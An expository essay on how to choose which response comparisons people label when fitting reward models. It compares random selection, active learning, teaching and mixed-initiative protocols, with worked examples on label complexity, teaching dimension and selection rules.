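# Mixed-initiative versus active learning for collecting human preference labels

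## Three ways to choose what a person labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for shaping how a language model behaves. Developers train a model on large amounts of text, then on examples of good answers, and then collect preference labels, which are people's judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They use these labels to fit a reward model, a function that scores responses, and use the scores to train the language model further. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that developers ask for comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

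There are three ways to choose the two responses a person compares. A computer can draw the pair at random, an algorithm can pick a pair whose order the labels so far leave in doubt, or the person can pick or write the pair to get a point across. The choice affects how much information each label adds, because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a comparison with a nearly certain outcome adds little.

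The value of choosing well what a person labels depends on the price of a label. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimated that one crowdworker preference sample costs $1.30 to $1.55. They divided a labour bill of at least $60,000, from a data collection that its organisers described in 2022, by the 39,000 to 45,000 samples collected. A synthetic sample, in which one language model writes the conversation and another labels it, cost them one to two cents. They then trained three open models on each kind of data. For general helpfulness, synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. A language model judged the results, and the researchers checked it against their own judgements on 50 comparisons per task.

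For everyday helpfulness, a developer may do better to buy machine labels than to economise on human ones. The case for using fewer human labels is stronger where a machine cannot replace the person. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) gives the example of medical assistance, where a single label may take expert knowledge and careful thought. The cost of such labels can't be estimated from crowdworker rates.

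### From comparisons to a reward model

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt x and two responses A and B, it sets

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A response whose reward is one unit higher has a 73% chance of being chosen, rising to 88% for two units and 95% for three. The model therefore allows for rater error, which is most likely when the rewards are close.

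Developers fit the reward model by looking for the function r that makes the observed labels most probable. This means maximising the sum, over all labels, of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). In practice they take a pretrained language model, replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number, and train the whole network on this objective. Liu and colleagues also describe a simpler, linear version, in which the reward is a weighted sum of the response's features. Fitting the weights is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features. Both versions use only differences in reward, so adding the same number to every reward changes no prediction, and the labels can't determine the absolute level of reward.

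### An example with one unknown

A linear reward with a single unknown weight is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that every response has a score for accuracy and a score for brevity, and that a person's reward is

r = accuracy + k × brevity,

with k somewhere between 0 and 8. The target, meaning the thing that the learner should acquire, is k: the number of points of accuracy that this person would give up for one more point of brevity. Setting the weight of accuracy to 1 loses nothing as long as the person always picks the response with the higher reward, because multiplying all rewards by the same positive number leaves every choice as it was.

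Suppose two responses match except that one is a point briefer and the other is c points more accurate. The reward of the brief response exceeds that of the accurate one by k − c, so a person's choice between them shows whether k is greater or smaller than c. Learning k therefore means locating a threshold on the line from 0 to 8. (Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of picking the brief response is σ(k − c), so answers are close to coin flips when c is near k.) If the line ran from 0 to 1 instead, this would be the textbook task that *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses to introduce the difference between learning from data and learning from a teacher.

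The version space is the set of hypotheses that agree with every label so far. In the example, it starts as the whole line from 0 to 8. If the person rejects the brief response at c = 5 and accepts it at c = 2, the version space shrinks to the interval between 2 and 5. A question at c = 6 would then waste the person's time, since the answer at c = 5 already settles it. This method relies on correct answers, because a single wrong one can permanently exclude the true value of k.

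Label complexity is the number of labels a protocol needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. *The Label Complexity of Mixed-Initiative Classifier Training* (Suh, Zhu and Amershi, 2016) defines it formally for classifiers, which are rules that sort items into classes. Training has label complexity n if, with n or more labels, the learned rule's error rate is within ε of the best available rule's error rate with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the distribution of items. Here ε is the largest acceptable gap between the two error rates, and δ is the largest acceptable chance of exceeding that gap.

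In the brevity example, an estimate of k is wrong only on comparisons where c falls between the estimate and the true value. If c is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 8, the error rate is the distance between the estimate and the true value divided by 8. An estimate that is off by 0.4 therefore gets 5% of comparisons wrong.

Work on language models does not always set the same goal for the learner. Zhao and Jun require the learner to order every pair in a fixed pool correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ, and they assume that the pool contains no exact ties. Earlier work that they discuss requires only that the response the reward model ranks first has a true reward close to the best available. A reward model can meet this weaker requirement and still put the second- and third-best responses in the wrong order. Label counts from two papers are therefore comparable only if the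 papers share a goal.

### Who chooses

Suh and colleagues distinguish computer-initiated, human-initiated and mixed-initiative protocols. The computer-initiated protocol is more commonly called active learning, and the human-initiated one amounts to teaching. Random selection should be included as a baseline.

| Protocol | Who chooses the item | Who gives the label | Who decides when to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
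| Random selection | Nobody; chance draws it | The person | Whoever sets the budget |
| Active learning | The learner, using the labels so far | The person | The learner, once it can guarantee ε and δ |
| Teaching | The person | The person | The person |
| Mixed-initiative training | The person or the learner | The person | The learner, in the version that Suh and colleagues analyse |

An item is whatever the person judges, which for preference labels is a prompt with its candidate responses. In the brevity example, random selection draws c by chance. In active learning, the learner chooses a value of c and the person answers. In teaching, the person chooses the value and gives the answer with it ("at c = 3 I would take the brief one"). A mixed protocol lets either the learner or the person choose c.

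In active learning, each choice of what to label depends on the answers collected so far. The learner scores the candidate items with a formula, called the selection rule, and selects the highest-scoring one for labelling. A list of comparisons fixed in advance, however well designed, does not count as active learning because the answers cannot change it. Real labelling projects tend to fall between the two. Zhao and Jun note that at scale it is more realistic for a learner to send out a batch of comparisons and update when the whole batch comes back.

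A mixed protocol also needs a mechanism for deciding whose turn it is. In the mechanism that Suh and colleagues study, the person goes first and may supply labelled items up to a fixed cap, equal to the teaching dimension (the size of the smallest set of examples that would teach the learner the target concept). The learner then takes over, starting from those items, and the person only answers its questions. Other mechanisms could alternate between the person and the learner.

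Random selection is the baseline for the other protocols because it requires no strategy for choosing what to label. Zhu and colleagues call it passive learning. In work on preference data, it takes the form of random pair sampling. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) compares its own methods of pairing responses with random pair sampling.

The term "mixed-initiative" is much older than reward models. Jiang and Arkin (2015), in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Interaction*, trace its first known use to 1970, when Carbonell applied it to a tutoring program that held a dialogue with students. Horvitz applied it to office software in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test case was a program that read incoming e-mail and offered to make calendar entries, and he examined when such a program should act, ask the user, or leave the user alone.

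*Mixed Initiative Interfaces for Learning Tasks* (Wolfman, Lau and colleagues, 2001) applied the idea to machine learning. Its program, SMARTedit, learned text-editing tasks from demonstrations, and in early trials people had trouble judging how many demonstrations to give. One user gave ten when the program had learned the task after two. Another gave only one before asking for predictions, and had to click through many wrong guesses. The researchers then let the program propose the next step, including which example to work on, while the user could still overrule it.

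Jiang and Arkin hold that initiative is mixed only when each side may take control from the other. The person-first mechanism is a fairly weak example by that standard, because once the learner has control, it keeps it to the end. It is also the mechanism that has a worked-out theory.

### Choosing, labelling and explaining

To label an item, a person reads it and judges it, but to choose one, they have to find or invent an item that would give the learner new information. Wolfman and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which the user gains control but has to find the example. They also treat selecting an existing example and creating a new one as separate activities, each of which the user or the learner can do.

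With language models, one can choose the prompt, the responses or the rater. The learner that Zhao and Jun study picks from a pool of prompts that each already have two responses. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a pipeline for building preference datasets, chooses the responses and leaves the choice of prompts to future work. Liu and colleagues note that one can also choose the rater, since some people are more reliable than others.

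Label complexity counts labels and ignores all of this effort. Suh and colleagues use the count as a stand-in for human effort because it makes the mathematics tractable, but they concede that finding an item may take more thought than labelling one. A protocol that needs fewer labels can therefore take more of a person's time. Some labels also take more effort than others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) has the person pick the best of N responses, and recommends a larger N when human labels are scarce and a smaller N when a language model can supply labels cheaply. When N is above two, each label requires more reading than a choice between two responses.

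All the protocols also restrict the person to communicating through items and labels. In the brevity example, someone who could state the rule would need only one sentence, "a point of brevity is worth three points of accuracy". Zhu and colleagues note that people can teach through features or rules, provided that the learning algorithm can accept them. Often, though, a person can recognise the target without being able to write it down. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who knows exactly which facts they want to pull out of web pages and can point to typical cases, but cannot specify the model that would find them automatically. Everyone is in this position with reward models, because nobody could dictate the weights. Even a linear reward on the internal features of LLaMA 7B, a small language model by present standards, has 4,096 of them.

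## What the learner saves by choosing the comparisons

Suppose the person in the brevity example never errs and their k is 3.1. The learner's task is to narrow the range for k from 0–8 to an interval of width 1/8. Its first question is at the midpoint, c = 4. The person picks the accurate response, which puts k below 4. At c = 2 they pick the brief one, which puts k above 2. Four more questions, at 3, 3.5, 3.25 and 3.125, leave the interval from 3 to 3.125. This procedure, called binary search or bisection, halves the interval with each answer, so six answers reduce its width from 8 to 1/8.

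Random comparisons do much worse. After n of them, the version space is the gap between the nearest c below k and the nearest c above it, and its expected width is about 16/(n + 1), or 1/8 when n is 127. Most of the answers add nothing, because once the version space is a quarter of a point wide, only one random question in 32 falls inside it. Halving the width from 1/8 to 1/16 takes one more answer by bisection and 128 more at random.

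A learner can get most of this saving without looking for midpoints. If it draws c at random but skips every question whose answer it can already infer, it needs about nine answers on average. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, calls such learners "mellow" and is surprised by how much they save.

### How the counts grow with accuracy

The lecture notes by Jamieson, Cano and colleagues (2018), *Binary Classification*, derive the count for random labels in a few lines. A hypothesis with an error rate above ε agrees with a random label with probability below 1 − ε, so it survives n labels with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). With |H| hypotheses, the chance that any bad one survives is at most |H|e^(−εn). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives

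n = (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

For 64 candidate values of k, ε = 1/64 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 458 labels. That is more than 127 because the formula holds for any set of 64 hypotheses and allows for unlucky samples. The number of labels grows in proportion to 1/ε, so reducing the error tenfold takes ten times as many labels. Binary search needs only about log₂(1/ε) labels. Dasgupta points out that binary search needs about 20 labels where random selection needs a million.

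No selection rule can guarantee a better result than six in the brevity example. A series of n two-way answers can come out in at most 2^n ways, and the learner has 64 intervals to tell apart. Suh and colleagues quote a general lower bound for the case where some hypothesis fits the labels perfectly:

AL ≥ log(1 − δ) + max(VC, log(1/ε)).

AL is the label complexity of active learning. VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of items that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. It is 1 for thresholds and d for a linear reward on d features. With the 4,096 features of LLaMA 7B, an active learner therefore needs roughly 4,096 labels in the worst case, when each comparison in the pool depends on a different feature and no answer implies another.

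Choosing the comparisons may also save many labels when the reward is linear. Dasgupta, in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, reports that about d log(d/ε) labels are enough to learn a flat boundary through the origin, compared with d/ε when items are chosen at random, if the items are spread evenly in all directions. Comparisons under a linear reward have a boundary through the origin, since swapping the two responses reverses both the feature differences and the answer, but the differences in a real pool may not be spread evenly. For decision trees, *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives an algorithm whose label count grows, under certain assumptions, only as a power of the logarithm of the dataset's size.

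### Searching blind for a first example

Bisection works because every answer shows whether k is higher or lower. Many targets give no such hint.

Suppose a person prefers a response to a fixed fallback, such as a one-line refusal, only if the response is between a and b words long. Response lengths are spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 words. If the person rejects a 500-word response, the learner cannot tell whether the acceptable range is higher or lower.

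Suh and colleagues describe a two-phase method for this task, with lengths rescaled to run from 0 to 1. In the blind search phase the learner tries 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on, until it hits an acceptable length or the spacing falls to ε. This takes at most

2 / max(b − a, ε)

labels. From the acceptable length it then runs one binary search for each end of the band, at a cost of at most 2 log₂(2/ε). With ε = 0.01, the two binary searches take about 15 labels. The blind search takes at most 8 if the band is 250 words wide, but up to 200 if it is 10 words wide. In the narrow case the total grows like 1/ε, just as it does with random labels.

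A better search order would not help. Dasgupta proves this by dividing the line into 1/ε slices and supposing that the target is either empty or exactly one slice. A rejection rules out only the slice it falls in, so the learner has to check about half the slices to find the target with probability one half, whatever its selection rule and however many unlabelled items it has.

With more features the search gets far more expensive. If a response is acceptable only when each of d features lies within its own band, the acceptable region is a box. The formula that Suh and colleagues give for such boxes is

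2 / max(w, ε)^d,

where w is the width of the narrowest band. With w = 0.1, one feature costs up to 20 labels, two cost 200 and three cost 2,000.

Rare bad behaviour in a language model has the same structure. Suppose that one response in a thousand contains some dangerous kind of advice. A learner that draws responses at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one, and until then its labels are consistent with the behaviour not existing. Comparing responses doesn't help, because if neither contains the advice, the answer carries no information about how heavily the reward should penalise it. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a hate-speech filter. A random batch of text is unlikely to contain any hate speech, but a simple web search finds plenty. A person who can supply one known example reduces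 the number of labels needed to learn an interval from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

In *The True Sample Complexity of Active Learning*, Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman read the same mathematics more hopefully by separating finding a good rule from proving that it is good. For a band of width w, finding a first example inside it takes about 1/w labels. That number does not grow as ε shrinks, so the number of further labels needed grows only with log(1/ε). If the band is empty, a learner that rejects everything is right from the start, but needs about 1/ε labels to prove it. They prove that for any class with a finite VC dimension, active learning eventually needs far fewer labels than random selection to find a good rule.

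For safety work I think the less hopeful count is usually the relevant one.

A developer who wants to claim that a reward model misses no rare failure needs to verify the learned rule as well as find it, and verification takes about 1/ε labels.

### Rules for choosing a comparison

A reward model with thousands of weights has no midpoint to ask about, so an active learner needs a rule for choosing comparisons. The main rules are easiest to compare on the brevity example, at the stage where k is equally likely to be anywhere between 2 and 5. The person then picks the brief response with probability p = (5 − c)/3.

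*Uncertainty sampling* picks the comparison with p closest to 1/2. *Expected information gain* picks the one whose answer should reduce uncertainty about k the most. With error-free answers, the gain is the entropy of the answer, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is one bit at c = 3.5, 0.47 bits at c = 2.3 and zero at c = 6. *Volume removal*, which Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2017, maximises min(p, 1 − p), the share of hypotheses that the less helpful answer would eliminate. *Ensemble disagreement* fits several models to the same labels and picks comparisons on which they disagree. All four rules pick c = 3.5 or a value close to it, so here they amount to bisection.

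They come apart when the rater follows the Bradley–Terry model and the learner knows some rewards better than others. Suppose that a prompt has four candidate responses, with these estimated rewards and standard deviations:

- A: 2.0 ± 0.2
- B: 1.8 ± 0.2
- C: 0.5 ± 1.0
- D: −2.0 ± 0.2

*ActiveUltraFeedback* estimates rewards with an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, using the ensemble's mean as the reward and its spread as the uncertainty. In the table below, p is the predicted probability that the first response wins, and v is the variance of the estimated difference in reward. The upper bound p⁺ is the value of p when each reward moves one standard deviation in the first response's favor, and the lower bound p⁻ is the value when each moves one standard deviation the other way.

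| Rule | How it chooses | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | largest min(p, 1 − p) | A, B |
| Volume removal | largest min(p, 1 − p), with p averaged over all hypotheses | A, B |
| Ensemble disagreement | largest v | C with any other |
| Expected information gain | largest H(average p) − average H(p) | B, C |
| D-optimal design | largest log det(M + p(1 − p)xxᵀ) | B, C |
| G-optimal design | smallest value, after the label, of the largest xᵀM⁻¹x in the pool | B, C |
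| Infomax | largest p⁺ − p⁻ | B, C |
| Double Thompson sampling | the best response in each of two random draws of the rewards | usually A, B |
| MaxMinLCB | the response with the best worst-case p⁻, then its most dangerous rival | A, B |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | the best response in one draw, the worst in another | usually A, D |
| DeltaUCB | largest p⁺ | A, D |

Both design rules use x, the difference between the two responses' features, and M, the Fisher information matrix, which sums the information about the weights from the labels collected so far. Liu and colleagues show that each comparison adds p(1 − p)xxᵀ to M. The inverse of M approximates the variance of the estimated weights, so D-optimal design shrinks the overall region of uncertainty around the weights, while G-optimal design shrinks the variance of the comparison whose estimate is most uncertain.

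Adding one comparison multiplies the determinant of M by 1 + p(1 − p)v. A D-optimal learner that chooses one pair at a time therefore picks the pair with the largest product of p(1 − p), the uncertainty about the answer, and v, the uncertainty about the rewards. This explains much of the table. A and B are nearly tied, so the answer is uncertain, but the learner already has precise estimates of both rewards and the product is only 0.02. C and D have a large v, but D would lose about 92% of the time, so the product is 0.07. For B and C, the product is 0.17.

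Volume removal has a related flaw. A pair of identical responses has p = 1/2 under every hypothesis, so it gets the top score even though the answer would provide no information. Expected information gain subtracts the randomness in the answer that would remain if the rewards were known, so it gives such a pair a score of zero.

The last five rules in the table come from, or build on, work on dueling bandits, in which a learner compares options two at a time. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB look for the best response and do not try to learn every reward. They keep returning to A and B, and double Thompson sampling includes C only in the roughly 6% of draws where C ranks first. *ActiveUltraFeedback* introduces double reversed Thompson sampling and DeltaUCB on the hypothesis that pairs with a large gap in quality are good training data for a language model. A and D are such a pair, but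 comparing them reveals little about the rewards, since A should win 98% of the time.

A weakness of all the rules that use p is that p comes from the reward model the labels are supposed to improve. Liu and colleagues add that the design rules rely on local approximations, and that nobody has fully studied how accurate these are for deep networks. Zhao and Jun's design also accounts for how hard each pair is to order, which matters when answers are noisy.

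### Picking from a pool or writing a new pair

Bisection assumes the learner can ask the person about any value of c. A learner that picks from a pool has to use the nearest comparison available. In the brevity example, a pool of 127 random comparisons would be enough, since it divides the line into 128 gaps and binary search finds the right gap with seven labels. The pool is as large as the set random selection would have needed, but 120 of its comparisons never need a label.

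A larger pool of unlabelled items can sometimes reduce the number of labels needed. Dasgupta constructs a case in which a small fraction τ of the items are especially revealing, and a learner that has them needs only about log(1/ε) labels. To find them, it must collect on the order of 1/τ unlabelled items. Collecting that many is worthwhile when a language model can produce responses for a fraction of a cent and a doctor provides the labels.

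A learner that writes its own comparisons does not depend on luck in this way. But it is hard to write two responses that differ by exactly 3.5 points of accuracy, and an artificial pair may not resemble anything users will see. *ActiveUltraFeedback* uses an intermediate approach in which 30 language models answer each prompt and the selection rule chooses among the 435 possible pairs. Still, no rule can select an example of a rare failure if none of the 30 responses contains one.

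### Sampling bias

Selected labels are an unrepresentative sample, and this can lead a learner to the wrong answer for good. Dasgupta illustrates the problem with four groups of items on a line, holding 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent of the data. In terms of the brevity example, suppose that the groups are, in order of increasing c:

- *small gains* in accuracy (45%), where the person picks the brief response;
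- *medical questions* (5%), where they always pick the accurate one;
- *borderline gains* (5%), where they pick the brief response in the lower half and the accurate one in the upper half;
- *large gains* (45%), where they pick the accurate one.

The person makes no mistakes, but no single k describes all their choices. A threshold just below the medical questions misclassifies only the lower half of the borderline group, an error rate of 2.5%. A threshold in the middle of the borderline group misclassifies every medical question, an error rate of 5%.

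A learner that uses uncertainty sampling starts with a few random labels. If it starts with ten, there is a 60% chance that none of them covers a medical question. If the fitted threshold then lands in the borderline group, the comparisons nearest to it are all borderline, and so is every later query. The learner settles at 5% error, however many labels it collects. Langford notes in the lecture slides *Active Learning* that this happens in practice.

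One remedy is to keep every threshold that is still plausible instead of a single fitted one. After the first random labels, these include thresholds on both sides of the medical questions. They predict different labels for those questions, so the learner selects the questions for labeling.

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2009) offers another remedy. The learner looks at each item in turn, requests its label with some probability q, and counts each label it gets 1/q times. An item with q = 0.05 has a one-in-twenty chance of being labelled, and counts as twenty items if it is, so on average every group has its proper weight. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 50 are medical. At q = 0.05, the learner would label two or three of them, and together they would count for about 50. That is enough to show that the threshold in the borderline group has twice the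 error rate of the better one.

The method works only if q is above zero for every item. Most of the rules in the table take the pair with the highest score, which gives every other pair a probability of zero. No weight can make up for labels the learner never requests. Very small values of q are also a problem because a few heavily weighted labels then dominate the estimate. With q = 0.05, there is an 8% chance that none of the 50 medical questions gets a label. Beygelzimer and colleagues set q according to how much the remaining hypotheses differ in their loss on the item, and prove that the learner then never needs many more labels than random selection would. Their guarantee covers the logistic loss that developers use to fit reward models.

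They also prove a limit on what any active learner can save when no hypothesis fits perfectly. If the best hypothesis has error rate ν, and ε is at most half of ν, the learner needs on the order of dν²/ε² labels in the worst case, where d is the VC dimension. Random selection needs on the order of dν/ε². Active learning then reduces the number of labels by a factor of about 1/ν instead of exponentially. That factor is 40 when ν is 2.5%.

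## What a teacher who knows the target saves, and how near people come

A person who knows that their own k is 3.1 can supply two answered comparisons instead of waiting for the learner's questions. They choose the brief response at c = 3.05 and the accurate one at c = 3.15. This places k between 3.05 and 3.15, a narrower interval than bisection reached with six answers. The person can narrow it further by moving the two values of c closer together, still using only two comparisons, whereas bisection needs more answers for more precision.

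Teaching saves more where an active learner has to search blind. If the acceptable lengths run from 500 to 510 words, a learner can need up to 200 labels to find that range. The person can specify it with four, by rejecting 499 and 511 words and accepting 500 and 510. For a box in d features, the person needs 2d + 2 labels. Two accepted responses at opposite corners show that the box is at least that large, and one rejected response just beyond each of its 2d faces shows that it is no larger. With three features, that is 8 labels, compared with up to 2,000 for a blind search when the narrowest side is 0.1.

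### The teaching dimension

The usual reference for this count is a 1995 paper by Goldman and Kearns. A teaching set for a hypothesis h is a set of examples, labelled as h would label them, that rules out every other hypothesis in the class H. The teaching dimension of h, TD(h), is the size of its smallest teaching set. The teaching dimension of the class, TD(H), is the largest TD(h) of any hypothesis in H.

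Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, give an example in which the items are the whole numbers from 1 to 10. Each hypothesis accepts every number from some θ upwards, with θ between 1 and 11. To teach θ = 9, the teacher shows that 8 is rejected and 9 is accepted. The two extreme hypotheses need only one example each, because showing that 1 is accepted teaches θ = 1 and showing that 10 is rejected teaches θ = 11. TD(H), the largest number of examples that any hypothesis needs, is therefore 2.

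If θ can be any real number, the definition stops working. However close together the teacher puts the two examples, infinitely many thresholds fit between them, so no finite set singles out the target and the TD is infinite. The way out is to tolerate a small error. Zhu and colleagues write the teacher's problem as

minimise Cost(D) subject to Risk(θ̂) ≤ ε, where θ̂ = Learner(D).

D is the set of examples, Cost(D) is usually their number, and the risk measures how far the result θ̂ is from the target. For a learner that keeps a version space, the condition means that every hypothesis left in that space is within ε of the target. With ε at 5% in the brevity example, c = 2.7 and c = 3.5 satisfy the condition, because every k between them is within 0.4 of 3.1.

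Some targets in a class can take far more labels to teach than others. A teacher can convey the ten-word band with four labels, but a person who accepts no length at all has to show a rejection every ten words, 99 in total, because any wider gap could hide an acceptable band. The same is true of a language model's rare failures. A teacher who knows of a dangerous kind of response can convey it with a few examples, but one who knows that there isn't any would need many examples to show that.

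### Why active learning cannot need fewer labels

Cakmak and Thomaz state in *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010) that an active learner can never learn faster than a passive learner with an optimal teacher. They credit the result to Angluin and to Goldman and Kearns.

If an active learner always identifies the target within n questions, whichever hypothesis in H it is, then the questions it asks when the target is h, together with their answers, form a teaching set for h. If another hypothesis h′ in H agreed with all of those answers, the learner would ask the same first question when h′ was the target and get the same answer, so it would ask the same second question, and so on until it wrongly named h. That contradicts the assumption that it always identifies the target, so no such h′ exists and TD(h) ≤ n. This holds for every h in H, so TD(H) ≤ n.

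When the learner only has to come within ε of the target, the proof shows only that the list is a teaching set at accuracy 2ε. This is because the learner's final answer is within ε of both h and h′, so the two can differ on up to a fraction 2ε of the items. Bisection needs one more question to recover the factor of two.

A learner that is allowed to fail occasionally can get slightly below the bound. Suppose the target is either one of 100 slices or nothing. A teaching set for "nothing" must include all 100 slices, but a learner that checks 95 at random and reports "nothing" if it finds no target is right at least 95% of the time.

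The inequality doesn't guarantee that teaching takes fewer labels than active learning. If each of the 4,096 comparisons in a pool depends on a different feature, the teacher has to supply all 4,096 labels, as many as an active learner has to request.

### What the teacher has to know

The count of two in the brevity example assumes that the teacher knows the target, which hypotheses the learner considers, and how the learner uses the labels, and that the teacher never mislabels an example.

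The saving depends on how precisely the teacher knows the target. Someone who knows only that their k lies between 2.5 and 3.5 can honestly label those two values of c. This leaves the learner with an interval one point wide, and the learner must ask three more questions, by bisection, to narrow it to 1/8.

A teacher can easily be wrong about which hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose the teacher thinks the learner is looking for a single k, but the learner allows a different k for each of ten topics. Two comparisons about cooking leave the other nine values anywhere from 0 to 8, and a complete teaching set has 20 comparisons. *Preference-based Teaching* (Gao, Ries and colleagues, 2017) notes that enlarging a class of hypotheses never lowers its teaching dimension. A teacher who underestimates the range of hypotheses the learner considers will therefore tend to stop too soon. With a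 neural reward model, nobody can list the hypotheses.

How the learner uses the labels matters just as much. If it sets its estimate halfway between the nearest accepted and rejected values, it gets k = 3.1 exactly from labels at c = 2.1 and c = 4.1, though neither value is close to k. If it takes the lowest k that fits, it gets 2.1 from the same two labels. Zhu and colleagues describe a partial remedy for a teacher who knows only the general type of learning algorithm. The teacher can give a few examples, ask the learner to predict a new one, and infer the missing details from its answer.

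The smallest teaching set has no extra labels to offset a wrong one. If each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, both are right about 90% of the time. The ideal comparisons are also the ones nearest to k, where a rater's answers are close to random. A teacher who knows the number 3.1 can still work out the right label, but one who judges each pair by feel will often get it wrong.

### Learners that fit a single model

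Developers train a reward model by fitting one set of weights rather than keeping a version space. They often add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², where θ stands for the weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets how strongly the penalty pulls them towards zero. Liu and Zhu derived the teaching dimension for three such learners: ridge regression, which fits numerical ratings by least squares; the support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest margin; and logistic regression, which is the Bradley–Terry fit for a linear reward.

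The table gives their results for learners without a constant term, the relevant case because a constant cancels out of every comparison. The last column applies the formulas to the brevity example, with λ = 1 and weights of 1 and 3.1, so ‖θ‖² = 10.61.

| Learner | Examples that make every choice right | Examples that fix the exact weights | Exact weights in the brevity example |
|---|---|---|---|
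| Ridge regression | not applicable | 1 | 1 |
| Support vector machine | 1 | λ‖θ‖², rounded up | 11 |
| Logistic regression | 1 | λ‖θ‖² / 0.278, rounded up | 39 |

These formulas don't depend on the number of features. A single comparison can teach the learner to make every later choice correctly, even when the reward has 4,096 weights, because the penalty keeps the weights at zero except where the data move them. After one comparison, the weights therefore point in the direction of that comparison's feature difference. To teach k = 3.1, the teacher needs a pair in which the chosen response is 1 point more accurate and 3.1 points briefer. The learner then fits weights in the ratio 1 to 3.1.

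This label would be useless to a version-space learner. A response that is both more accurate and briefer wins for every value of k, so choosing it rules out none of them.

Getting the exact size of the weights takes more labels because each label can pull only so hard against the penalty. Suppose the teacher repeats the same comparison n times, and the chosen response leads by t units of reward. At the fitted weights the two forces balance, which gives

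n × t / (1 + e^t) = λ‖θ‖².

The fraction t / (1 + e^t) peaks at 0.278, when t is about 1.28. So n must be at least λ‖θ‖² / 0.278.

The ridge learner needs only one example, but its label may have to be false. Suppose the target weight is 3, the penalty λ is 1, and the teacher shows an item whose single feature equals 1. An honest rating of 3 leads the learner to a weight of 1.5, because the penalty pulls the estimate down. Zhu and colleagues explain that the teacher has to exaggerate to compensate, and here a rating of 6 gives the correct weight. An honest teacher can come close by choosing an extreme item. With a feature of 10 and a rating of 30, the learner fits a weight of 2.97. A teacher who doesn't know λ cannot reach the target exactly with any finite set of examples.

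### Collusion, and learners that rank their hypotheses

A single comparison whose features spell out the weights is close to a code. Theorists want to exclude codes because a teacher and a learner could otherwise agree in advance that k is the value of c in the latest comparison, and one example would always be enough. Gao and colleagues adopt Goldman and Mathias's rule that a learner that settles on h after seeing some examples must keep h when it sees further examples that agree with h. The code breaks this rule because a further truthful comparison at c = 5 would change the learner's answer to 5.

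The logistic learner fails it too. It learned the ratio 1 to 3.1 from a single comparison. Suppose we keep that comparison, leave λ at 1, and add one more truthful label, in which the person chooses a response that is one point briefer over one that is two points more accurate. The fitted weights become −0.30 for accuracy and 0.67 for brevity, so greater accuracy now lowers a response's score. The tiny teaching sets in the table work only if nobody adds ordinary data to them.

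Two other models of teaching follow the rule and still need fewer examples than the classical teaching dimension. In *recursive teaching*, the teacher and the learner set aside the hypotheses that are easiest to teach, then those that are easiest among the rest, and so on. With the eleven thresholds on whole numbers, θ = 1 and θ = 11 need one example each. Once those two are set aside, 2 and 10 also need one each, then 3 and 9, and so on, so every threshold needs only one example.

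In *preference-based teaching*, the learner has a fixed ranking of hypotheses and adopts the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. "Preference" here means the learner's ranking, not a person's choice between responses. Suppose that in the brevity example the learner always takes the lowest k that fits, and the person picks the brief response in a tie. A single comparison at c = k, with the brief response chosen, then teaches k exactly. Further truthful labels don't change the estimate, so the rule holds. Recursive teaching doesn't help here, because on a continuous line no threshold has a finite teaching set to begin with.

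Gao and colleagues prove that preference-based teaching never needs more than six examples to teach a flat boundary, whatever the number of features. Mansouri, Chen and colleagues (2020) unify these models in *Preference-Based Batch and Sequential Teaching*, where the classical teaching dimension corresponds to a learner that ranks all hypotheses equally. They also construct learners whose ranking changes as they learn, and show that the number of examples these learners need grows in proportion to the VC dimension. For learners with a fixed ranking, the best general bound grows with the square of the VC dimension.

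All of these results assume that the teacher knows the ranking. In a neural reward model, the architecture and training procedure determine the ranking, and a person writing comparisons cannot look it up.

### Teaching a reward through behaviour

A teacher can also convey a reward by showing what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner watches someone act and looks for a reward function that makes those actions the best available. Each demonstrated action works like a batch of comparisons, since it marks one option as better than every alternative in that situation.

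Cakmak and Lopes published the first algorithm for choosing such demonstrations in 2012, according to Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*. Brown and Niekum later improved it by taking into account that different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour. Lopes and Melo define the teacher's problem as finding the least costly demonstration from which the learner infers a reward that produces the target policy. (A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation.)

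Their example has five states. From state 1 the learner can go straight to a state worth 1, or pass through state 2 on the way to a state worth 2. From state 2 it can also end up in a state worth 0. In the remaining states both actions have the same effect. If the learner values future rewards enough, the teacher needs to show only two actions, one in state 1 and one in state 2.

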